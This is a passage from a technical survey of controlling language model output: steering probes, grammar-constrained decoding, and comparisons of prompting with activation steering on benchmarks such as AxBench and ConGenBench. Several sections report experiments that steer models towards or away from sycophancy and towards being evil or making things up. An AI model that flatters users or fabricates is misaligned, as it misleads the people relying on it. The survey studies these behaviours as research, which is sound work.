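MetaCtrl and AutoCRAT are designed to get correct answers with few tokens, and the decoding adapters are designed to get correct answers within a token limit. Users presumably want both accuracy and brevity, but they can't give these modules any other goal. AutoCRAT's designers can choose how much length counts in its score, where the original weight is 0.2. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the average length on three tests from 1,007 tokens to 522, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.0%. But each new weight requires training the module again, so users can't adjust it for each request.

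Some controllers also aim to improve accuracy and reduce cost, but without changing the text. *Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attaches two small networks to a frozen model's activations. One predicts whether the model can handle the current task or should pass it to a larger model. The other chooses between answering, asking for more information, using a tool and declining. On a set of tasks on Android phones, a small model alone succeeded 47% of the time and a large one 58%. Switching between them succeeded 60% of the time and reduced the bill for the large model from $2.70 to $0.25.

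Fewer modules control how a model behaves towards the user. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) steer six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They stopped a model after each sentence of its reasoning, had it finish the answer ten times from that point, and counted how often the behaviour appeared. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict this frequency from the model's activations. During generation, the model writes several candidates for each sentence, and the method keeps the one with the highest or lowest predicted frequency. FUDGE makes the same kind of prediction for single tokens, and Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorers make it for blocks of text.

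The sycophancy test uses posts from people who describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Without steering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B sided with the user in 69.7% of cases. Steering lowered this to 13.8% or raised it to 93.9%, although 8% and 15% of the answers, respectively, no longer followed the required format. For Qwen3-14B, steering lowered the share from 69.8% to 33.3% or raised it to 88.0%, and all the answers kept the format.

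Choosing among sentences that the model wrote itself also helps preserve fluency. On the first model, ordinary activation steering raised perplexity in 9 of 12 cases, compared with one for choosing sentences. Activation steering was often stronger on the two other models, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B, but on three of the six behaviours it made nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's answers unusable. The drawback of choosing sentences is that the model has to write several versions of each one.

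The sycophancy figures show strong control over the verdict, but not necessarily better judgement. Every post in the test comes from someone most human readers thought was in the wrong, so a model that condemned every user would get a perfect score. A fair test would also include people who did nothing wrong and check that the steered model still takes their side.

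## Hard constraints and room to reason

The control modules in the last two sections make some tokens more likely and others less likely, so an unwanted token can still appear. Constrained decoding rules such tokens out. Software that reads a model's output as data needs that guarantee, because one missing bracket can make the whole output unusable. Researchers disagree about the drawbacks, especially whether a model reasons worse when it has to write in a fixed format.

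### Masking and renormalising

At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and bans the rest. This is masking. Softmax then renormalises the remaining probabilities, which means rescaling them to add up to one:

$$p_C(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]}{Z_t}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 for a valid token and 0 for a banned one, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the valid tokens. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, a wrong answer 0.2, and text that breaks the format 0.2. Then $Z_t$ is 0.8, so the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and that of the wrong answer to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Both rise by the same factor because the mask checks only the format.

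The constraints are usually written as a grammar, a finite set of rules that generates every valid text. A parser follows the text as the model writes it and determines what may come next. For example, if the format requires a whole number after `"answer":`, the parser permits a digit there but not a letter.

Masking was uncontroversial when the task was only to translate sentences into a formal language. In *BenchCLAMP*, Roy, Thomson and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned several models on such tasks. With 500 training examples, masking raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model T5-3B from 43.5% to 48.7% on one set of requests to a digital assistant. With the full training set, it added only 0.4 points, probably because the model had already learned the format. None of these tasks required the model to write out its reasoning.

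### The evidence that formats hurt

The dispute began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave models the same questions in several formats in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. In one condition, the prompt asked for JSON with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. In another, they also switched on "JSON mode", a setting that guarantees valid JSON, presumably by masking. In the last-letter task, models join the last letters of several names, and in the diagnosis task, they choose from 49 diseases.

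| Model | Task | Plain text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last letters | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Diagnosis | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |

The restriction helped on the diagnosis task, probably by keeping the model to the listed options. Part of the collapse on the reasoning tasks came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode responses put the answer field before the reasoning field. The responses were valid JSON, but the model gave its answer before writing any steps.

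The middle column also weakens the case against masking. No tokens were banned there, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell 27 points when it was only asked for JSON. Llama-3-8B did better in JSON mode than with the request alone. Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K accuracy was 23.4% when Tam and colleagues named the JSON fields they wanted and 87.0% when they asked for JSON without naming them.

A newer OpenAI setting, which enforces a specified set of fields, hurt accuracy much less. With it, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in plain text, and 3 points higher than in plain text on the last-letter task. Tam and colleagues averaged each result over nine prompt wordings, and both differences are smaller than the standard deviation of the plain-text scores across those wordings.

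Kurt wrote the rebuttal *Say What You Mean* for .txt, a company that makes structured generation software and so has an interest in the outcome. An independent re-examination, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), accepts the company's main points about Llama-3-8B: poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model to extract the answers. It still concludes that structured output can lower accuracy.

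### What a model can't compute in a few tokens

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a grammar that allows only final answers limits which problems a model can solve, however capable the model is. The proof covers grammars with a finite number of possible answers, such as "yes" and "no".

1. If the number of possible answers is finite, the longest has some fixed number of tokens, N. Longer questions don't get longer answers.
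2. To produce one token, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers. An earlier theorem shows that a circuit of fixed depth can do the same computation. The circuit consists of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. A longer question makes the circuit wider but not deeper.
3. Masking multiplies the result by a list of zeros and ones, which adds only a fixed amount of depth.
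4. Stacking N of these circuits gives one that produces the whole answer. If each has depth C, the total depth is N × C, which is still fixed.

With a depth of 100 per token and answers of at most three tokens, the total depth is at most 300, however many cities the question describes. Problems that such circuits can solve form a class called $TC^0$. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that some simple problems lie outside this class, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If they are right, no model of this kind can answer that question correctly for every network when its grammar permits only "yes" or "no".

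A chain of thought removes the limit set by a fixed number of layers, because each new token adds another pass through the layers and the model can read its earlier steps. Banerjee and colleagues build on a result that a model with a fixed number of layers can imitate any step-by-step computation by writing one token per step. They show that a grammar of the form "reasoning, then answer" can permit this too.

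The theorem concerns questions of unlimited length, so it doesn't prove that a particular model will fail on a short word problem. The same limit applies without masking if a model immediately answers "yes" or "no", because it also produces only a few tokens.

### Reasoning first, then constraining

CRANE applies grammar masking to only part of the model's output. The prompt includes an instruction to put mathematical expressions between << and >>. The model reasons without constraints until it generates <<, and then the program masks tokens that the grammar doesn't allow. Masking stops when the model generates >>, and the cycle can repeat for intermediate expressions.

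Banerjee and colleagues tested it on GSM-Symbolic, whose word problems contain variables instead of numbers. If fog takes t minutes to cover every d miles of a city y miles across, the reference answer is y//d*t, where // is whole-number division. They used greedy decoding and eight worked examples in the prompt. The last row averages all nine models.

| Model | Answer only, no mask | Answer only, masked | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
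|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |
| Average of nine models | 27.0% | 28.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |

In the first two columns, the model wrote only an answer, and masking raised average accuracy by 1.3 points. CRANE's 8.3-point lead over the masked answers therefore comes from leaving room for reasoning. Its 5.1-point lead over unmasked reasoning comes partly from avoiding syntax errors. The share of valid expressions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 82% to 94%. The mask may also have helped by banning variables that weren't in the problem. The reasoning models averaged fewer than 270 tokens per problem, far fewer than they normally write, so their scores may not reflect ordinary use.

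FOLIO, the second test, has 203 reasoning problems in English. The model translates each problem into formal logic, and a theorem prover checks the translation.

| Model | Reasoning, no mask | Masked throughout | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.7% | 28.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0% | 37.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 39.4% | 46.3% |

Here, masking from the first token beat free reasoning on all three models. The prover's language permits comments, so even the strict grammar let the model write out its reasoning. A grammar with comments has infinitely many valid texts, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Masking also repaired many invalid formulas. For Llama, the share the prover could read rose from 57% to 86%.

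CRANE depends on the model writing the delimiters. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed a variant, later named InWriting, that lets the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token and constrains everything after that. The trigger can be the token that normally ends the model's response. The program then has the model write the answer again in the required format, which adds fewer than 15 tokens.

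### The same prompt with and without masking

Four of the same six researchers returned to the dispute later that year. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that earlier comparisons changed the prompt and the output format along with the masking. They kept the first two fixed and turned only the masking on or off, using eleven open-weight models, one of which only extracted answers. They distinguish three types of constraint:

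- Format constraints enforce the layout, such as JSON with an answer field that can hold any text.
- Validity constraints also ban answers that can't be right, such as anything but four letters when the question gives four names.
- Reasoning constraints restrict how the model reasons, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

In their comparisons on GSM8K and two versions of the last-letter task, using format and validity constraints together never lowered a model's average accuracy. The next table shows results for the two constraints separately on the last-letter task with four names, using InWriting.

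| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Most of the gain came from the validity constraint. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". With a mask requiring four letters, it wrote "oyaa". The mask specified only the length, and the missing letter came from the model's own reasoning. This works when something about the answer is known in advance, which isn't the case for many questions.

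The reasoning constraint had mixed effects. The forced opening raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.8% to 77.7%. On the 2026 AIME, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. These AIME scores varied by several points between runs.

Reasoning inside JSON still lowered accuracy when both formats had masking. Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.4% on GSM8K when it reasoned in a JSON field, compared with 75.8% when it reasoned freely and then wrote JSON. On the last-letter task, the scores were 9.8% and 65.2%. The model also wrote only 73 tokens in JSON on that task, compared with 157 when it reasoned freely, so the format may have led it to skip steps even though the field had room for them. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt and the requested format, because the gaps also appear without masking.

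### Why masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking does no harm under certain conditions. They take the prompt $x$ and the finished reasoning $R$ as given and consider the correct answer $Y^*$, which has $T$ tokens. If the constraint permits this answer, masking divides the probability of each of its tokens by $Z_t$, so

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \;\ge\; P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

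Each $Z_t$ is a share of the total probability, so it can't exceed 1, and dividing by it can't lower the answer's probability. Suppose the answer's two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and the valid tokens total 0.8 at the first position and 0.9 at the second. The answer's probability rises from 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to 0.54 / (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.75. The mask also can't hurt under greedy decoding if the model would have written the correct answer in the right format without it, because it bans none of the answer's tokens and the output stays the same.

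The two proofs are compatible because they concern different parts of the calculation. The overall chance of a correct answer is

$$P(Y^* \mid x) = \sum_R P(R \mid x)\,P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

which adds up, over every possible chain of thought, the chance of writing it times the chance of then answering correctly. Nguyen and colleagues hold $R$ fixed and show that masking the answer can't lower the second factor. Banerjee and colleagues consider a grammar that changes the first factor by ruling out every chain of thought except an empty one.

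Suppose a model is right 80% of the time after reasoning. Without reasoning, it is right 30% of the time, wrong 60%, and writes invalid text 10%. Masking the direct answers raises their accuracy from 30% to 33%, as the second proof requires. But a developer who replaces free reasoning with an answer-only grammar sees accuracy fall from 80% to 33%. If the grammar also constrains the reasoning but leaves some room for it, as a JSON field does, neither proof determines the effect on accuracy, so the developer would have to test it.

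### Correct answers in the wrong format

The second proof also depends on the researchers' rule that a correct answer counts as wrong if it doesn't follow the required format. Suppose the answer to a problem is 64, and after its reasoning a model writes "64" with a probability of 0.2, "sixty-four" with 0.5 and "60" with 0.3. A mask that permits only digits raises the probability of "64" to 0.4. Under the researchers' rule, accuracy doubles from 20% to 40%. If either form counts as correct, accuracy falls from 70% to 40%.

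Strict parsing affects the reported gains from masking. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B for JSON on GSM8K, it scored 0% without masking and 86.7% with it. The parser had accepted only 0.2% of the unmasked responses. The model's arithmetic can't have changed that much, since it scored 82.9% when it reasoned freely and then wrote JSON without a mask. One common fault in the study was valid JSON inside a Markdown code block, which many applications can read. Strict marking is reasonable for software that would reject such output, but it can't show whether masking harms the reasoning.

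In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) marked answers more leniently. If the parser couldn't read a response, they searched the text for the answer, and for mathematics a language model judged whether the result was equivalent to the correct one. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6.

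The prompt therefore caused most of the loss, as Nguyen and colleagues concluded, but masking added to it. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 84.0% in free text. Asking for JSON in the prompt lowered its score by 9.1 points, and adding masking brought the total loss to 15.6 points. These masks covered the reasoning as well as the answer, so the results don't contradict the proof. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and only three of those effects appeared solely with masking.

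Among commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average with masked JSON than in free text. GPT-5.4 nano also gained from masked JSON on two of the three tests, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points with an XML grammar and by 3 points when the prompt only asked for XML. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites another study that found that the output format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. Whether a format lowers accuracy seems to depend on the model and on how well its software handles that format.

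Separating answering from formatting helps. Lee and colleagues had the models answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a second step, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The same approach worked for writing. Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but by only 0.5 when it converted a finished draft.

### How masking distorts the choice between texts

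Even with a fixed prompt and format, masking changes which valid texts the model tends to write. The mask checks whether a valid ending is possible, but not how likely one is. Suppose a text can start in two ways. Path A has a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of its continuations end validly. Path B has a probability of 0.1 and always ends validly. Both can lead to a valid text, so the mask permits both, and the model takes path A 90% of the time.

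Rejection sampling, as described in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), also produces valid texts, by drawing complete outputs and discarding the invalid ones. Valid texts on path a have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those on path b have 0.1, so path a's share of the total is 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%. Masking therefore chooses path a about eleven times as often as rejection sampling does.

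This is consistent with the guarantee about correct answers. If the correct answer lies on path b, its probability is 10% with or without masking. Rejection sampling would raise it to 92% but need about nine attempts for each valid text. The distortion is small if the model already gives nearly all its probability to valid text at every step, so a clear description of the format in the prompt should reduce it.

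In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect by asking a model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without constraints, it complied about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that permits only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, compliance fell to 30%. The model started with 0 about half the time, because the mask permitted it, and then could only complete the string as 00000.

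### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which aims to sample valid texts in the proportions that rejection sampling would give. The correct probability of the next token is

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,c(x_{\le t})}{\sum_{y} p(y \mid x_{<t})\,c(x_{<t}, y)}$$

where $c$ is the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would finish with a valid text. This is Bayes' rule, as in soft steering by modules, with validity as the attribute. Masking replaces $c$ with 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely. In the example above, the correct values are 0.01 for path a and 1 for path b.

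Calculating $c$ exactly would require considering every possible continuation, so their algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from repeated attempts. It starts with ordinary masking. After generating each text, it lowers its estimates of $c$ based on how much probability the banned tokens had at each step. If the model first takes path a and the banned tokens there have 99% of the probability, ASAp lowers its estimate for that path from 1 to 0.01. The next attempt has only an 8% chance of taking path a. The estimates never fall below the true values, and Park and colleagues prove that they converge to those values with enough attempts.

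That can take a long time. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to discover each error before it can account for it, so it works well when a few errors make up most of the probability of invalid output. If errors are scattered over many branches, ASAp becomes about as slow as rejection sampling.

Park and colleagues generated 2,000 programs per problem with Mistral-7B. On one text-processing problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs, while masking produced only 12. On another, ASAp converged slowly and produced 69, while masking produced 363. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same set of problems. Matching the model's distribution helps when the model already gives high probability to a correct solution, but the distortion from masking can also happen to make a correct solution more likely.

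ASAp is also too slow to be practical for most everyday requests. According to *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), it needed about 84 minutes for one database query under a full SQL grammar. The paper's own method, SHIM, trains a small correction once for each grammar instead of learning from every new text, and took 3 to 4 seconds per query. In Lee and colleagues' tests, however, masking caused less than a third of the average loss from structured output, so even perfectly correcting its distortion may leave most of that loss.

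## Do these methods control text better than a prompt does?

A mask can guarantee valid JSON, but it can't guarantee polite or exciting text, because no grammar defines those properties. In most direct comparisons on instruction-tuned models, asking for such properties in a good prompt has worked at least as well as decoding and activation methods, with less damage to the text. Those methods do better mainly when the model's training works against the request, or when they are combined with a prompt.

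### A plain request against four decoding methods

In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) tested control methods built for untuned models on instruction-tuned ones. They released ConGenBench, which contains 17 sets of writing tasks and 18 sets of labelled examples, and tested 7-billion-parameter models on part of it. In most tasks, the model received the start of a text and had to write a continuation with some property, such as a positive tone.

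The plain request was one added sentence, such as "Make the output nontoxic", with no attempt to improve its wording. It was compared with FUDGE, DExperts, NeuroLogic and Air-decoding. NeuroLogic greedily generates a continuation for each candidate token and checks whether the result meets the requirement. Air-decoding modifies DExperts to prevent attribute collapse. For style tasks, the classifiers that guided the methods were trained on the models' own texts, labelled by GPT-3.5.

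Three paid raters scored each text from 1 to 10. Each method produced 50 texts per task, or 20 for world news. The table shows the average scores for the tuned version of Mistral-7B. Ashok wrote all the human texts, so they represent one competent writer. The last column shows the standard deviation the paper reports for each measure, averaged over models and methods.

| Requested property | Human | Plain request | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Standard deviation |
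|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 7.92 | 7.86 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 0.43 |
| Positive | 8.04 | 8.11 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 0.51 |
| About world news | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 0.38 |
| Sensationalist | 7.24 | 7.20 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 0.33 |
| Exciting | 7.44 | 7.53 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 0.46 |

The prompt scored higher than FUDGE and NeuroLogic on every task. Its lead over both methods was larger than the standard deviation for positive tone, world news and excitement, but not for sensationalism. For toxicity, its lead over FUDGE was larger than the standard deviation, but its lead over NeuroLogic was not (a lead of 0.38 against a standard deviation of 0.43).

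However, a standard deviation is not a margin of error, and Ashok and Póczos don't say what theirs was calculated over. If it was the scores of individual texts, an average over 50 texts would be uncertain by only about 0.43 / √50 = 0.06, and even the smaller toxicity gap would be far too large to be due to chance.

The scores for the request and the human writer never differed by more than 0.09 on these five tasks. On a sixth, a two-sentence ironic story, Ashok scored 7.91 and the request 7.65. This gap, which the paper calls notable, is less than half the standard deviation of 0.61. The decoding methods have no scores for irony because they were too slow. FUDGE took 14 hours to write five stories, and NeuroLogic hadn't finished one after 24 hours.

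### Exact counts

Ashok and Póczos also asked for continuations of a given length and used a program to check the length. The next table shows the tuned Mistral's success rates, averaged over five sets of prompts. Reranking means generating several candidates with beam search and keeping the one that best meets the requirement.

| Requirement | Reranking | Plain request | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
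| 1 to 10 words | 2% | 75% | 20% |
| Exactly 5 words | 0% | 20% | 9% |
| Exactly 10 words | 0% | 11% | 14% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 5% | 95% | 45% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 53% | 89% | 94% |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 64% | 85% | 95% |

People can meet these requirements almost every time. The model usually kept to a range of words or a number of sentences, but seldom to an exact number of words. The wording may have made exact counts harder, since the template asked for a number "between" two limits, and a request for exactly five words may have read "between 5 and 5".

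The paper also reports that no method ever wrote a text with exactly one noun or exactly two verbs, yet nearly every text met the requirement to contain no pronouns. The pronoun result is hard to believe for story continuations. A faulty checker that hardly ever recognised a noun, verb or pronoun would produce the same pattern, so these results are weak evidence about the models.

Mistral-7B dates from 2023, so its success rates don't show what current models can do. A program can also enforce a five-word length without relying on the model to count. It prevents the text from ending before the fifth word and then forces it to end, which may leave the sentence unfinished.

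Activation steering seems poorly suited to controlling counts. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) point out that some instructions take an argument, such as the number in "include two sections", and that steering towards a single attribute doesn't model the argument. A vector for "has sections" can have a stronger or weaker effect, but it can't specify two sections.

### Five hundred concepts

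The best-known comparison of prompting with activation steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It takes sets of 500 concepts from the labels of a sparse autoencoder and has two tuned Gemma-2 models work each concept into answers to ordinary instructions. The concept is usually unrelated to the instruction. In one example from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), the instruction is a request for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is terms about online gambling.

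The 0-to-2 score, a harmonic mean of ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, comes from AxBench. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five other instructions, while the prompt had no strength to adjust.

The table gives scores for the original methods and some later ones. Single-layer activation methods edited layer 20.

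| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with a few added weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS, a direction trained on pairs of answers | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer, a network that generates the vector | 0.742 | 1.091 |
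| A-PSR, trained to imitate a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, and methods that did well at detection or steering didn't necessarily do well at the other. A linear classifier on the activations was among the best detectors, but steering with its direction scored only about 0.1.

Later papers questioned whether AxBench had tested sparse autoencoders fairly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) nearly tripled the autoencoders' score by keeping only directions that affect the output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the directions with tags from Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and came close to LoRA's score. Prompting also improved with these simpler labels and still scored higher.

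The results also depend on which concepts are tested. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes AxBench because many of its concepts are very fine-grained and its instructions weren't designed to test them. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting again did best on AxBench, but the paper's own activation method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion on all three models.

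The winning prompts were also more elaborate than a plain request. Another language model wrote one for each concept, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that its own versions averaged 93 tokens.

### A module that imitates the prompt

A-PSR, the first activation method in the table to beat the prompt clearly on both models, learned from it. Heyman and Vandeputte ran a model with and without a steering prompt on the same answer and measured how far the prompt moved the activations at each token. It moved them a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their module therefore computes a separate strength for each token:

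$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

Here $h$ represents the activations at one token, $v$ is the steering vector, and $v$, $w$ and $b$ are learned in training. If α is 1 and $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5 at the word "casino", the module adds 1.5 times the vector there, but if the sum is −0.4 at "the", the module adds nothing.

A-PSR does this at every layer, and training minimises the difference between its activations and those the prompt produces. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama-3.2-3B towards sycophancy, the module's activations in the later layers were closer to the prompt's than the activations from paraphrases of the prompt were.

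A-PSR leads on AxBench because it expresses the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant than the prompt's. Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off for 23 methods, including an engineered prompt, which a language model wrote for the concept, and a simple prompt, which is a fixed sentence with the concept filled in. Their results are changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-2B, on the same scale from 0 to 2.

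| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Simple prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven side effects with equal weight. On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the engineered prompt without a larger average side effect. The simple prompt is easier to outperform, since LoRA expressed the concept more strongly with the same loss of relevance and almost the same fluency.

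The engineered prompt also kept all of its improvement in the overall score when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. A-PSR kept 92% of its improvement, and HyperSteer kept 57%.

### Compliance without a usable answer

When steering output language, compliance is easy to distinguish from usefulness because a program can count Chinese characters. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found a direction in each model's activations that separates two languages and added it during generation. On Qwen3.5-2B, a prompt turned English output into Chinese in 83% of cases, steering in 90%, and the two together in 95%. Each turned Chinese output into English every time.

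The 90% comes from one chosen setting. Across the whole range of layers and strengths, only 29% of the model's steered texts were mostly Chinese without being badly repetitive.

Srivastav then gave the same model 200 school science questions:

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid final answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
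| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering controlled language better than any other method in the table, but it never produced a valid answer. Moderate steering is a viable alternative to the prompt. It controlled the language much better than the prompt did, and its lower accuracy might be due to chance. Most of its lost accuracy came from formatting failures, since 92.5% of its valid answers were correct.

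### What the scores can miss

Rule checks like those in IFEval are easy to run and repeatable, but they don't measure the quality of the text. The part-of-speech results in ConGenBench suggest that these checks can also be wrong.

Classifiers can score text for loosely defined properties such as toxicity, but methods like FUDGE already use a classifier to choose words. Scoring their output with the same classifier would reward text that exploits the classifier's mistakes. ConGenBench therefore includes more than one dataset per property where possible, so that researchers can train one classifier for steering and another for scoring.

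Model judges can grade almost anything, but their reliability varies. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the AxBench judge had given a concept score of 0 to some texts that were about the requested topic. In a small trial, students gave some higher scores than the judge did, but the trial showed no clear bias towards any method.

Combining the grades with a harmonic mean can also give a useful answer and a much less useful one the same score. Suppose one answer about the minor houses lists them properly and mentions gambling once, earning 1 for the concept and 2 each for relevance and fluency. Another is full of casino terms but barely answers the question, earning 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency. Both have a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, but someone who wanted to know about the houses would much prefer the first.

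Tests of side effects would distinguish the two, but they cover only what their designers thought to measure. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The paper finds that side effects can be forecast before steering, which would help developers decide what to test.

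### Predicting whether steering will work

Unlike a prompt, a steering vector must be set to the right strength, which differs between concepts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.4 million steered answers generated by three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer no longer makes sense). Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600.

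Averaged over all strengths, steering succeeded in only 11% to 23% of attempts, depending on the model and method. These averages include many strengths that were bound to fail, so they understate how well steering works at a well-chosen strength. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters, which a user can request directly in a prompt, were the hardest to control by steering. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with the difference between average activations succeeded 12% of the time for these features, compared with 27% for personas and topics.

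Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome without generating the whole answer. Their program steers the model for up to six tokens, runs the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the activations. A classifier made of many small decision trees predicts one of the three labels. Over 75% of the information it used came from the first two tokens. The direction the activations moved mattered more than how far they moved.

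The classifier was scored by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights the three labels equally, with 1 as a perfect score. For vectors made from average differences, it scored about 0.80 on concepts from its training and 0.72 on new ones. It correctly labelled about nine in ten oversteered answers. Its most common error on successful answers was labelling them understeered.

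The program ranks all strengths by their predicted chance of success, then writes full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping when one works. It found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. Each full answer still has to be checked, and the search can't help if no strength works.

### Why prompting leads

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting does better because developers trained these models to respond to prompts. They describe steering as a kind of controlled damage. If they are right, prompting should work better on models that follow instructions better, and it should lose its advantage on models trained to resist the request.

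The evidence fits both predictions. Between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the prompt's score on AxBench rose from 0.731 to 1.075, while LoRA's fell slightly. Heyman and Vandeputte tested traits that developers train models to avoid (being evil, flattering the user and making things up). On Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt scored 71.6 out of 100 for expressing these traits, and A-PSR scored 83.9 with equally coherent text. On two Llama models, the same kind of prompt scored above 90, and A-PSR's advantage shrank to about one point.

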